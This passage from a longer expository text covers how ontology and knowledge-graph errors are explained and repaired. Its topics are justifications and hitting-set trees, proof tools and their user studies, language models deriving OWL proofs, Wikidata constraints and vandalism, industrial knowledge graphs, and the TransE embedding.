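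In *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (2007), Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn tried this search on a version of Galen, a medical ontology with more than 4,000 axioms. It took over seven hours for a single conclusion about the renal artery. They then had the classifier record which axioms it used to reach each conclusion, and pruned only those. This gave them a justification for every one of more than 27,000 conclusions in about ten minutes. The recorded sets contained five axioms on average and were only 2.6% larger than the pruned ones, so an editor could usually have read them without pruning.

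A program can also avoid testing the whole ontology by starting with axioms that share a term with the conclusion, adding axioms connected to those until the conclusion follows, and then removing any that are unnecessary.

To find all the justifications, programs often build a hitting-set tree, a method that Raymond Reiter published in 1987 for diagnosing faults. As *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2024) explains, each node of the tree is a justification, and each branch from it removes one of that justification's axioms. For the ticket office, the tree could grow like this:

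- The program finds the justification {1, 2} and makes it the root.
- It removes axiom 1. The conclusion no longer follows, so this branch ends.
- It goes back to the root and removes axiom 2 instead. The conclusion still follows, and a new search finds {1, 3}.
- From there it removes axiom 1 or axiom 3 as well. Either way the conclusion no longer follows, and the tree is complete.

Removing all the axioms along any finished branch removes the conclusion, because they form a hitting set, a set that includes at least one axiom from every justification. The ticket office example has two hitting sets with no unnecessary axioms: axiom 1 alone, and axioms 2 and 3 together. The tree therefore finds the possible repairs as well as the justifications.

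### A thousand justifications from thirty axioms

The tree can become enormous even for a small ontology. Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn give an example that amounts to a chain of ticket offices. For each i from 1 to n, it has three axioms:

$$B_{i-1}\sqsubseteq P_i\sqcap Q_i,\qquad P_i\sqsubseteq B_i,\qquad Q_i\sqsubseteq B_i$$

Every B₀ is both a P₁ and a Q₁, and either of these is enough to make it a B₁. The same happens at each later stage, so every B₀ is a Bₙ. With n = 10, there are 30 axioms. A justification for "every B₀ is a B₁₀" needs two axioms from each stage, the one that makes every B both a P and a Q, and one of the two that lead from P or Q to the next B. Choosing between P and Q at each of the ten stages gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications of 20 axioms each. Spending a minute on each would take 17 hours. With 60 axioms, there would be more than a million justifications.

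When a conclusion has very many justifications, no algorithm can list them all quickly. Baader and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find all justifications in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology and the number of justifications. Their proof applies when the user has marked some axioms as trusted and the program may choose only among the rest. Even deciding whether a conclusion has a justification of at most a given size is NP-complete, so finding the shortest explanation can be hard.

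But the 1,024 justifications make this ontology look harder to understand than it is. A person can describe them all in one sentence by saying that either route works at each stage. In logic, the same description is a formula that mentions each of the 30 axioms once. There are only 20 minimal repairs, because an editor has to break the chain at just one stage, by deleting either the axiom that leads into it or both axioms that lead out.

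A program can sometimes give the editor this kind of summary without listing every justification. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) presents algorithms that directly compute which axioms occur in at least one justification and which occur in all of them. In the chain, the axioms that occur in all of them are the ten that lead into a stage, and deleting any one of these removes the conclusion.

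The worst case is also far from typical. According to Peñaloza, a program called PULi can compute every justification for each of the 5,415,670 links between named classes in a version of SNOMED CT.

### How many justifications real ontologies have

In March 2011, Bail and colleagues downloaded the ontologies in BioPortal, a public collection for biology and medicine, and could read 218 of them. They counted justifications in the 35 left after several exclusions. These had 12,010 conclusions that followed from other axioms, with an average of 1.3 justifications each. The average justification contained 5.9 axioms, and the longest contained 20.

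As in SNOMED CT, most of these explanations are short. Ten of the ontologies had exactly one justification for each conclusion, 20 averaged between one and two, and five averaged more than two. The conclusion with the most justifications, in an extension of the Gene Ontology, had 236. Larger ontologies did not have noticeably more justifications per conclusion, or longer ones.

But the exclusions probably made the results look better. Bail and colleagues left out five ontologies that were too large for their software and another five with classes that could have no members, the kind of error editors want to debug. They also counted only links between a class and the classes directly above it, so a long chain of links could not produce a long justification. And the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus supplied almost two thirds of the conclusions, nearly all of which had one justification,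 and this pulled the average down.

Sometimes a single explanation covers hundreds of conclusions. One ontology of software had 318 conclusions of the form "this program is R software", where R is a programming language. Each followed from an axiom that the program is written in R and a shared definition of R software as anything written in R. Someone who understands one of these justifications understands all 318, so the ontology is easier to grasp as a whole than you would expect from its 2,080 axioms.

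### Which axiom to change

A justification narrows the search for an error, but it doesn't identify the faulty axiom. Removing any one of its axioms breaks the argument, so they all have the same logical status. The museum could let Bella stay by deleting the statement that she is a guide dog, and only someone who knows something about Bella can reject that repair.

Any repair may also remove conclusions that people want. If the ticket office deletes axiom 1, guide dogs no longer need tickets, but they also no longer count as working animals. If it deletes axioms 2 and 3, human companions get in free. Bail and colleagues call the number of other conclusions that a deletion would remove its "impact". A program can calculate this number, but a person has to decide which of those conclusions were right.

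Even a well-chosen deletion can fail to remove a conclusion if the conclusion was also entered directly. In the software ontology, somebody had entered all 318 statements about R software this way. Each statement is therefore a justification for itself, and correcting the definition of R software would leave all 318 in place. Of the 12,010 conclusions in the survey, 2,340 had been entered directly and also followed from other axioms.

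Repairing conclusions one at a time can also remove too much. An axiom in the survey occurred in three justifications on average, and one in the Experimental Factor Ontology occurred in 510. If the error is in a shared axiom, an editor who deletes a different axiom for each bad conclusion removes many axioms unnecessarily and leaves the error in place. It helps to look for conclusions that depend on others. Suppose an ontology implies that there can be no visitors, and therefore no visiting children. The justification for the second conclusion contains the whole justification for the first, so the editor should repair the first, and the second may then disappear.

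Editors can also change part of an axiom instead of deleting all of it. Axiom 1 contains two statements about guide dogs, and the justification {1, 2} uses only the one about working animals. A laconic justification leaves out the unused statement, which gives "a guide dog is a working animal; a working animal needs a ticket". An editor who sees this is less likely to delete the other statement in axiom 1 by accident.

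Peñaloza also describes methods that weaken an axiom just enough to remove the conclusion. At the ticket office, axiom 3 could become "a visitor's human companion needs a ticket", so people would still be charged. Axiom 2 would have to change too. The museum's earlier repair to its rule about staff was a weakening of this kind, and Bella still lost her free entry as a result. Weakening an axiom preserves more conclusions than deleting it, but the editor still has to check which ones were lost.

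### Adding the steps in between

Even a very short justification can be hard to follow. Suppose the museum's security ontology contains these four axioms:

1. No visitor is an exhibit.
2. Only exhibits have alarms.
3. Anything whose alarms are all silent is a quiet exhibit.
4. A quiet exhibit is an exhibit.

These four axioms entail that the museum can have no visitors. All four are necessary, so they form a justification, but many readers would look at them for some time without seeing why the conclusion follows.

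The problem comes from the word "all" in axiom 3. A visitor has no alarms, since only exhibits have them. In logic, "all its alarms are silent" is true of anything without alarms, because it has no alarm that could be making a noise. Axiom 3 therefore makes every visitor a quiet exhibit, axiom 4 makes every visitor an exhibit, and axiom 1 rules this out. Whoever wrote axiom 3 was thinking only of things with alarms. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, warns against a closely related mistake, reading "every A has only rs that are Bs" as implying that every A has such an r.

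A proof supplies the missing steps. In 2022 a group in Dresden released Evee, a set of plug-ins that build proofs inside Protégé. Protégé could already show proofs for conclusions in simple logics such as EL, and Evee added proofs for logics that also have "not", "or" and "only". Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022), in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, describe its elimination proofs, which get rid of terms one after another until only those in the conclusion are left. A proof of this kind for the security ontology could have three steps:

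- Axioms 3 and 4 give "anything whose alarms are all silent is an exhibit", which eliminates "quiet exhibit".
- This and axiom 2 give "everything is an exhibit", which eliminates the alarms.
- This and axiom 1 give "there are no visitors".

Most people would stop at "everything is an exhibit", which is plainly false. It follows from axioms 2, 3 and 4, so the editor can stop suspecting axiom 1. The proof shortens the search for the error, although it adds no information to the justification.

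It is difficult to decide how many steps of a proof to show. Alrabbaa and colleagues tried Evee on 327 conclusions from BioPortal, with a limit of five minutes each. It produced elimination proofs for 325 and more detailed proofs for 303. The detailed proofs were 90% longer on average, but their steps were about 10% simpler by a complexity score that Horridge and colleagues had developed for justifications. *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning (Technical Report)* (2023) describes the size of proofs as a major problem when using them as explanations. Cycorp had the same problem with its 16-page answers on the chemistry exam.

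Evonne, a separate program from the same group, deals with this by letting users list the terms they already know. It omits the explanation of any statement that contains only those terms, which Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2022), in *Evonne*, call condensation. This should work well for someone learning the ontology, but it is riskier for debugging, because a surgeon who lists "finger", "hand" and "amputation" as familiar could hide the steps that lead to the error.

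None of these methods helps when an expected conclusion is missing, as when SNOMED CT failed to classify heart attack under ischaemic heart disease. A conclusion that doesn't follow has no justification or proof. *Why Not?* (2023) extends Evee to such cases. One approach shows the user a counterexample, an imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true but the expected conclusion is false. Another, called abduction, looks for axioms that would produce the conclusion if added. Both could help an editor who already knows which link to expect.

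### What readers got from the proofs

Evee's developers interviewed ten people who often worked with description logics. In each of five tasks, the participants compared two proofs of the same conclusion and said which was easier to understand. In one task, six preferred the elimination proof, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another, all ten preferred the detailed proof to one from an existing program, because it was shorter and had simpler steps. The participants disagreed about whether a long proof with easy steps is better than a short one with hard steps. The developers did not test whether the participants had understood the proofs.

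*In the Head of the Beholder* reports four larger studies, most of which did include such tests. The proofs in these studies were either trees, with axioms at the ends of the branches and the conclusion at the root, or the same steps written out as text.

| Participants | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 students who knew some logic | Medical proofs, short or long, as text or trees | Short proofs rated easier |
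| 101 people online | Logic tasks and a general reasoning test | Reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in logic scores |
| 173 people online | Proofs with nonsense words, as text or trees | Average score of 2.36 out of 12 |
| 108 people online | Simpler proofs with letters, as text or trees | Average score of 2.30 out of 6 |

The 16 students looked at surprising conclusions from the research literature, including the finger amputation example. Some of them spotted the odd axiom immediately, without reading the proof. This interfered with the experiment, but it suggests that people who know the subject may need only the list of axioms to debug an ontology. The later studies prevented this by using made-up words, in sentences such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes".

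In the study with 173 people, participants ranked trees as easier to understand than text, but they scored no better with trees. Alrabbaa and colleagues found no evidence in any of the studies that one format led to better understanding. This is weak evidence that the format makes no difference. The 173 participants scored an average of 2.36 out of 12, so the questions were too hard to reveal much about the explanations. About 60% of them had never worked with propositional logic, the simplest kind of logic, and some of the paid volunteers seem to have rushed.

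The low scores suggest that a correct, complete proof with only a few steps can still be incomprehensible to most people. They are weaker evidence about ontology editors, who have training and know what the words mean. Wording also affects comprehension. Alrabbaa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people understood carefully restricted English much better than a standard OWL notation that uses English keywords. In another experiment, this notation was no more effective than logical symbols.

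The four studies did not compare proofs with bare justifications, so they don't show whether the extra steps help. Alrabbaa and colleagues expected this comparison to show a larger effect than the comparison between trees and text, and left it for future work. Participants also did not have to repair an ontology or predict what it would imply after a change.

### Justifications in plain English

Language models can write explanations in ordinary English, and *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) tests how often the models' reasoning is correct. The test used 350 conclusions from SNOMED CT and 70 from each of two smaller ontologies. For each conclusion, a model received the axioms of one justification mixed with an equal number of irrelevant axioms about similar things. It had to pick out the right axioms, reduce each to the part it needed, and derive the conclusion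 step by step. The models wrote their steps in logic, so a program could check every one.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best. On SNOMED CT, 83% of its answers had the required format, and 93% of those contained a fully correct derivation, so it succeeded in about 78% of all cases. The best open model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded in about 53%, and two others of the same size in fewer than 8%. The models struggled mostly with conclusions that needed more than a simple chain of "is a kind of" links. They date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since.

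Irrelevant axioms greatly reduced accuracy. With 20 of them for every relevant one, and without worked examples in the prompt, only 56% of o4-mini's well-formed answers had a correct derivation. If badly formed answers are counted as failures, its success rate was about 35%. At that ratio, a justification of seven axioms would be mixed with 140 irrelevant ones, while SNOMED CT has more than 350,000 axioms. It makes more sense to have a conventional program find the justification, which it can do without error, and to use the language model only to explain it.

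Yang and colleagues also gave o4-mini the axioms in English. It picked out the right ones almost as well as before, which suggests that the logic was harder for it than the notation. But the program that had checked the derivations could not process English, so nobody measured whether the plain-language explanations were faithful. Nobody measured this for SRI's hand-written explanations on the chemistry exam either.

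A language model could write each step in both logic and English, so that a program could verify the logic. A person would still have to check that the English means the same thing. In the security ontology, they would need to notice, for example, if "all its alarms are silent" had become "it has an alarm, and the alarm is silent". Most readers would expect the second version, which would allow the museum to have visitors.

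## Wikidata and industrial knowledge graphs: errors, vandalism and broken constraints

Wikidata is a free knowledge graph that anyone can edit, even without training in logic. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, launched it in 2012 to give Wikipedia's language editions a common store of facts. Voice assistants and other programs now use it too.

Wikidata had about 118 million items and more than 14 billion triples in July 2025, after 2 billion edits, according to *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations* (Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025). By October 2026 it had over 123 million entries. Farda-Sarbas (2024) reports that bots make most of the edits, which probably means that many statements were added without anyone reading them first.

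### What a statement contains

Every statement belongs to an item, which can be a person, place, idea or almost anything else. The item for the footballer Lionel Messi has a statement with the property "country of citizenship" and the value "Argentina". Editors can add qualifiers, such as the date when the citizenship began, and references to sources. Each statement also has a rank, which is normal unless editors change it to preferred or deprecated. For example, they deprecated the statement that Pluto is a planet instead of deleting it.

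Ranks affect which statements simple queries return. Suppose a city has one population figure, of normal rank. If somebody adds a newer figure and marks it as preferred, simple queries stop returning the old one, although nobody has edited it. You therefore can't tell from one statement alone whether a simple query will return it.

Wikidata also has no inference engine of its own. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) explains that users have to work out the consequences of its statements themselves. Wikidata distinguishes between "instance of" (Messi is an instance of human) and "subclass of" (human is a subclass of person). To find every person, a query has to follow one "instance of" link and then any number of "subclass of" links. A query that leaves out the subclass links gives a different answer from the same data. To predict what an application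 built on Wikidata will conclude, someone has to read the application's queries as well as the statements.

### Rules that warn but do not block

The community writes rules, called property constraints, about how to use each property. A type constraint on "occupation" requires anything with an occupation to be a person, an animal, a fictional character or something else on a short list. A symmetric constraint requires that if one person is listed as married to another, the second also be listed as married to the first. Another constraint rules out Guam as a country of citizenship and gives the United States as the suggested replacement.

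Wikidata saves edits that break a constraint but shows the editor a warning, according to a task description on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers plan changes to the software. Constraints can be mandatory, normal or suggested, but the software does not enforce even the mandatory ones. Peel (2022), in *Constraint-a-thon*, quotes the official help page's description of constraints as "hints, not firm restrictions".

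Wikidata is this lenient partly because it is meant to hold conflicting views. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) notes that Wikidata's community calls statements "claims", and that the software would accept several places of death for Elvis Presley, including one on Mars, although other editors might well remove the Mars claim.

A better reason not to enforce a constraint is that it may be wrong. Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, found that all 64 uses of the property "towards" broke its type constraint, which allowed it only for transport stops. But 28 of the 64 items were veins, and editors had used "towards" for the direction of blood flow. Enforcing the constraint would have blocked these correct statements about anatomy.

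Patel-Schneider and Doğan suggest another reason, that some community members resent anything that makes editing harder. They add that Wikidata doesn't warn editors about many kinds of error.

### Counting what editors removed

Shenoy and colleagues compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata, starting in 2014, and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed and not put back. Many of these were not errors. About 28% involved an item that editors had merged with a duplicate, and editors had replaced 61.5% of the removed dates with the same date in another format.

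Another 10 million statements were deprecated, and about 90% of these used five properties, four of them astronomical measurements such as a star's distance from Earth. This probably reflects how astronomy editors prefer to work more than it reflects errors in astronomy.

Few of the remaining statements broke a constraint. For type constraints, the share was 0.08% for mandatory ones, 0.76% for normal ones, and 20% for suggested ones. The 0.76% was still 3.6 million statements. Shenoy and colleagues estimated that repairing every type violation, including those where the value has the wrong type, would take about 4.7 million edits.

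Among removed statements that had a mandatory type constraint, 33% had violated it, about 400 times the rate among those that remained. This suggests that the constraints are good at finding bad statements, but the evidence is partly circular because editors use lists of violations to decide what to remove.

A constraint also detects only some kinds of error. If one person's item names a spouse but the spouse's item doesn't name that person, a program can detect the mismatch but can't determine whether to add the missing statement or delete the existing one. If both items wrongly say the two are married, they satisfy the constraint.

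### Repairing the data or changing the rule

Ferranti and colleagues compared Wikidata in 2019 and 2023 to find out what had happened to known violations.

| Constraint | Violations in 2019 | Of these, gone by 2023 | Violations in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item must belong to a listed class | 3.1 million | 2.6 million | 34.3 million |
| Property should have only one value | 2.8 million | 675,000 | 95 million |
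| Relation must hold in both directions | 3.7 million | 3.7 million | 253,000 |
| Property must not occur with certain others | 175,000 | 117,000 | 1.8 million |

The last two columns show that editors resolved most of the old violations of three of these constraints, yet the total rose enormously for three of the four because both the data and the number of constraints grew. Resolving that many old violations is still a success for a store that anyone can change.

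Editors also resolved many violations by deleting the constraint and leaving the data unchanged. Deleting the constraint was involved in 73% of repairs for the single-value constraint and 74% for the constraint against certain combinations of properties. Two constraints about where places and organisations are located accounted for nearly half of the repairs in the latter group. For one-sided relations, 95% of repairs involved removing the statement that broke the rule.

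Changing one rule can affect the number of violations more than years of work on the statements. Editors once had to give a date whenever they entered that somebody held a position, and about 375,000 violations disappeared when the community dropped that requirement. More than 1.8 million appeared when the community began to require a language for every official website and similar link. A change to the list of occupations allowed for cast members, which added 14 and removed two, coincided with 396,000 repairs and 863,000 new violations.

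The number of constraint violations is a poor measure of how accurate Wikidata is. It can fall because editors corrected the facts or because they abandoned a useful rule, and it can rise because they started checking something they had ignored before. An auditor would need to read the history of the constraints alongside the history of the data, which is possible because Wikidata makes both public.

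### When Jennifer Lopez had instances

Editors often confuse "instance of" with "subclass of". A single centrifuge is an instance of laboratory equipment, but "laboratory centrifuge" is a kind of equipment, so it should be a subclass. Shenoy and colleagues found 44,000 cases where editors had replaced "instance of" with "subclass of", and 444,000 where they had done the reverse.

According to Patel-Schneider and Doğan, Brasileiro and colleagues counted 15,177 cases in early 2016 where a class was both an instance and a subclass of another class. Five years later, Dadalto and colleagues counted more than two million, mostly in biology. Wikidata also grew a great deal in that time, but by much less than the 130-fold increase in these cases.

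A class of individual things, such as "human" or "ship", is first-order. A class of first-order classes, such as "watercraft type", is second-order, and so on. In June 2024 "human" did not qualify as first-order, partly because several people were listed as instances of themselves. "Bennifer", the press's name for a celebrity couple, was listed as an instance of Jennifer Lopez.

Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 120 items that were instances of themselves. Seven were correct and very general, such as "entity". The other 113 were mistakes that disrupted the order of 1,171 classes. Patel-Schneider and Doğan broke all 113 of these self-instance loops in a single batch of edits, and later removed some longer loops and other bad links. The number of classes that seemed to be sixth-order or higher, which is almost certainly an error, fell from 1,413 to 722.

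Another repair was less successful. More than 3,000 chemistry classes were both second-order and third-order, which is impossible for a class with any members. Patel-Schneider and Doğan traced the conflict to one general class above them and removed its link to the second-order classes. When they ran the query again, it returned 3,446 third-order classes with the conflict, up from 3,159. At least some of the conflict came from elsewhere, because "protein family" was second-order by one route and third-order by another. Ontology editors have the same problem when a conclusion has several justifications, because breaking one leaves the others intact.

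People who want to reason with Wikidata often rebuild its hierarchy first. *YAGO 4.5* (2023) describes a cleaned-up knowledge base derived from Wikidata. In Wikidata, English is both an instance of natural language and a subclass of a group of related languages, a mixture that standard reasoners for description logics can't handle. YAGO treats English as a class, so Roosevelt speaks "something that is an instance of English". *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (2024) reduces about 1.7 million classes to about 40,000 through several rounds of filtering. Such versions are easier to reason with, but their users depend on the cleaning program's choices as well as on what Wikidata's editors wrote.

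### One link and fifty thousand contradictions

Two classes are disjoint if nothing can belong to both. Wikidata's editors can declare classes disjoint, which SNOMED CT's logic cannot express. Every subclass of one disjoint class is also disjoint from every subclass of the other, so a single statement near the top of the hierarchy affects millions of classes. One such statement separates abstract entities, with 1.3 million subclasses, from concrete objects, with 2.8 million.

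In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024), Doğan and Patel-Schneider checked all 7,027 pairs of classes that editors had declared disjoint. Only 51 pairs had subclasses in common, but these produced 10,037,375 violations, nearly all of them items that belonged to both classes of a pair.

To find where the trouble started, they looked for what they call culprits. If A and B are disjoint, a class C is a culprit when

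$$C\subseteq A,\qquad C\subseteq B,\qquad\text{and no direct parent } P \text{ of } C \text{ has both } P\subseteq A \text{ and } P\subseteq B$$

Here ⊆ means "is a subclass of", so a culprit is the highest class on its branch that falls under both A and B. Everything below it inherits the contradiction. The ten million violations came from 14,480 culprits, an average of nearly 700 each.

One culprit was "biological sequence", a term for the order of the units in a molecule such as DNA. Its place in the hierarchy depended on these statements:

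- A biological sequence is a biomolecular structure, which makes it a concrete object.
- A biological sequence is a sequence, which makes it an abstract entity.
- Nothing is both a concrete object and an abstract entity.

Each of them is plausible, since a biologist may use the term for the molecule itself or for the string of letters that describes it. But together they put about 50,000 subclasses in contradiction. Doğan and Patel-Schneider removed the link to "biomolecular structure" and added one to "data", citing a biomedical ontology as their source. The removal alone resolved the contradiction, and the new link recorded which meaning they had chosen.

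A similar mistake accounted for about three quarters of the 14,480 culprits. Wikidata classified "gene" as an abstract entity, but it also classified more than 10,000 subclasses of "gene" as concrete objects. "Gene" was not a culprit because it was only on the abstract side. The search therefore stopped one level too low, and somebody had to notice what the culprits had in common. Doğan and Patel-Schneider proposed removing the link between genes and abstract entities, which would make genes physical. They had not yet made this change, to avoid disturbing the rest of their study.

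They chose the abstract meaning for biological sequences and the physical one for genes. Both choices are defensible, but so are the opposite ones. As with the axioms of a justification, logic alone doesn't determine which to use, so someone has to decide what each word should mean.

Doğan and Patel-Schneider estimate that if correcting "gene" removes all of its culprits, at most 3,728 mistakes remain as causes of the ten million violations. This figure may be too low, because once a culprit is fixed, one of its subclasses can still fall under the same two disjoint classes by another route and become a culprit itself. Even so, a small group of people could work through a few thousand cases. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) likewise describes the errors in the hierarchy as systemic but repairable.

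Sometimes the disjointness statement itself is wrong. Editors had divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, with no overlap, so a seaplane could not be both a watercraft and an aircraft.

### Who can run the queries

Patel-Schneider and Doğan could list every violation of the kinds they studied because Wikidata's statements are explicit and anyone can download them. But Wikidata's official query service was too slow for most of this work, so they used QLever, a faster engine from the University of Freiburg that at the time worked from weekly copies of Wikidata.

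Wikidata's official query service runs on Blazegraph, a database program that has had no major update since Amazon hired its developers about a decade ago. To keep the service working, the Wikimedia Foundation moved scholarly articles, about a third of all items, to a separate service, and finalised the split in January 2026. Bluerasberry (2026) explains in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* that the editing site has not been split. But a query that involves both articles and other items now has to combine results from two services, which Bluerasberry considers too difficult in practice.

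Bluerasberry declares an interest as a member of the team behind Scholia, a website that builds profiles of researchers from Wikidata. The team moved Scholia to a complete copy of the graph on QLever and had to modify about 400 queries. In June 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation and its German partner chose QLever to replace Blazegraph, and they aim to finish the move by the end of June 2027. People can inspect any statement in Wikidata, but until the move is finished, the official tools don't let them easily search all the statements at once.

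### Vandals and the programs that look for them

*Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) traces research on Wikidata vandalism to a collection that Stefan Heindorf and colleagues published in 2015. They identified just over 100,000 of 24 million manual edits as vandalism, or about 0.4%. A year later they built a detector that used 47 features of each edit and its editor.

*Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes a classifier that catches 89% of vandalism and reduces the number of edits volunteers have to check by 98%. If 4,000 of a million edits were vandalism, volunteers would check 20,000 edits and find 3,560 of the 4,000, but more than 80% of the edits they checked would not be vandalism.

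Those innocent edits would come disproportionately from new and anonymous users, because the classifier relies heavily on who made the edit. In 2019 Heindorf and colleagues found that their own earlier detector gave harmless edits by these users vandalism scores about 310 times as high as harmless edits by other users. They designed a new version that reduced the ratio to about 12. A trained classifier influences which Wikidata statements a person checks, and its reasons are much harder to read than the statements themselves.

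Some vandalism reaches people who have never visited Wikidata. Gizmodo reported that in July 2018 a writer's son asked Apple's voice assistant Siri how old the comics writer Stan Lee was. Siri answered, "Stan Lee died on July 2, 2018," but Lee was alive. Gizmodo's sources traced the answer to a Wikidata user who had added a date of death to Lee's item.

The false statement was easy to read. Its page history showed who had changed what, and anyone could undo the edit. But it had the form of an ordinary date of death, so checking its format or type would not have revealed the error. Siri's users heard only the answer, without the history or references that might have made them suspicious.

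Since October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland, which develops Wikidata, has offered a tool that lets AI systems search Wikidata in plain language. The tool gives language models a source that people can inspect and correct, but it could also pass errors, such as a false date of death, to the models' users.

### Graphs inside companies

Large companies have built their own knowledge graphs, some with far more facts than Wikidata has statements. Noy, Gao and colleagues, who worked at the companies concerned, describe five of these graphs in *Industry-scale Knowledge Graphs* (2019).

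| Company | Entities | Facts or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Microsoft | About 2 billion | About 55 billion |
| Facebook | About 50 million | About 500 million |
| eBay (planned) | About 100 million products | More than 1 billion |
| IBM (largest proven) | More than 100 million | More than 5 billion |

Noy and colleagues write that no single person can remember the detailed structures in Google's graph, let alone manage them, and that nobody could check all the facts in such a graph by hand.

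Google builds its graph from a few basic structures and repeats them at higher levels. Its types are instances of more general types, which Google calls metatypes. Engineers can therefore write one rule, that creators must exist before their creations, and apply it to every painter and painting. Noy and colleagues report that new developers, once trained in these principles, can understand the full range of structures in the graph. This is an encouraging claim about whether people can understand a large knowledge base as a whole, but it comes from insiders, who report no test of it, and it concerns the kinds of facts in the graph, not the individual facts.

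Facebook's engineers wanted always to be able to explain why their knowledge graph contained an assertion, even though they did not expect every value to be right. They therefore recorded where each piece of data came from. They also rebuilt the whole graph from its sources every day. The next rebuild would presumably have undone any correction made only to the finished graph, so lasting corrections had to be made in a source or in the program that combined the sources.

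Provenance is hard to use when there is too much of it. *Industry-Scale Knowledge Graphs* gives the example of the actor Will Smith, one of about 200 people of that name in Wikipedia. Microsoft's Bing assembled its entry on him from 108,000 facts on 41 websites. A wrong birthday might come from an unreliable website, or from an accurate one about a different Will Smith that Bing mistakenly matched to the actor.

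IBM deliberately postponed some of these decisions. Its system could leave an ambiguous name unresolved until somebody asked a question, then use the question to choose a meaning. This makes sense for finding unexpected connections, but a person reading the graph beforehand couldn't tell which meaning the system would choose.

Outsiders can inspect very little of this. Someone who searches for the architect I. M. Pei sees a panel with a few facts about his education, awards and buildings. They can't see the other 70 billion assertions, list the ones that break a rule, or look up who changed one. Noy and colleagues give no error rate for any of the five graphs. Wikidata looks worse than its commercial counterparts partly because anyone can count its errors.

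### Facts that programs collected

Other graphs get most of their facts from programs that extract them from web pages. In 2014 researchers at Google described Knowledge Vault, an experimental store of 1.6 billion triples. They gave each triple a probability of being true, based on which extraction programs had found it, how many pages it was found on, and how well it fitted an existing database. About 324 million triples, or 20%, had a probability of at least 0.7, and 271 million had a probability of at least 0.9.

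Even if these probabilities were exactly right, up to 27 million of the 271 million most probable triples could be false. A person could still read any triple and check it elsewhere. But the probabilities came from trained statistical models, so it was much harder to see why one triple was rated likely and another doubtful.

Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which started running in 2010. It used the statements it had already collected to find new patterns in text, then used those patterns to find more statements. After 67 days it had collected 242,453 statements, of which an estimated 74% were correct. Its accuracy fell during the run, with about 90%, 71% and 57% of new statements correct in three successive stages.

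NELL had learned that cookies were baked goods, and it mistakenly added internet cookies to the category. Because people write about deleting both internet cookies and files, NELL then inferred that files were probably baked goods too. Mitchell described the result as an avalanche of mistakes.

Anyone can read the assertion "a file is a baked good" and see that it is wrong. But deleting it would have left in place the pattern that produced it, which would have kept producing similar errors. Mitchell instead corrected the mistake about internet cookies and had NELL relearn baked goods from the beginning.

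## Knowledge graph embeddings: what is lost when triples become vectors

Even large knowledge graphs have many gaps. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, cite DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, in which 58% of scientists had no link to their field of expertise in 2015. Link prediction tries to fill such gaps by guessing missing triples from patterns in the existing ones. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, imagine a graph that records that Peter Jackson directed *The Fellowship of the Ring* and that *The Two Towers* is its sequel. If directors in the graph often direct the sequels to their films, Jackson probably directed *The Two Towers* too.

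Most link predictors use an embedding rather than an explicit pattern of this kind. An embedding represents each entity as a vector (a list of numbers) and each relation as another vector or a simple operation on vectors. A formula turns these numbers into a score for any possible triple. To answer "Peter Jackson directed what?", the program tries every entity in the graph as the answer and ranks them by score.

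Researchers test a link predictor by hiding some known triples and checking how high it ranks the hidden answers. One common measure, Hits@10, is the share of questions whose right answer ranks in the top ten. Another, the mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and averages the points.

### Adding a relation to an entity

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced one of the simplest embeddings, TransE, in 2013. It adds the vector of the relation to that of the first entity, or head, and the result should be close to the vector of the second entity, or tail:

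$$\mathbf h+\mathbf r\approx\mathbf t$$

The score is the distance between the two sides, so a smaller number means a more plausible triple. Here is an invented example with two numbers per vector:

| Entity or relation | Vector |
|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 2) |
| Lyon | (1.2, 1.8) |
| Madrid | (0, 3) |
| France | (3, 1) |
| Spain | (2, 2.5) |
| capital of | (2, −1) |

Paris plus "capital of" is (3, 1), the position of France. Madrid plus "capital of" is (2, 2), which is 0.5 from Spain and 1.41 from France. The program therefore ranks Spain above France as the answer for Madrid, even if nobody has entered that Madrid is the capital of Spain. But Lyon plus "capital of" is (3.2, 0.8), only 0.28 from France, so the false triple that Lyon is the capital of France scores better than the true one about Madrid. Nobody can fix this by deleting a false statement, because none is stored, and no number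 in the table is wrong by itself.

Training starts with random vectors. For each true triple, the program makes a corrupted one by replacing the head or tail with a random entity, and calculates a penalty:

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma+d(\mathbf h+\mathbf r,\mathbf t)-d(\mathbf h'+\mathbf r,\mathbf t')\big)$$

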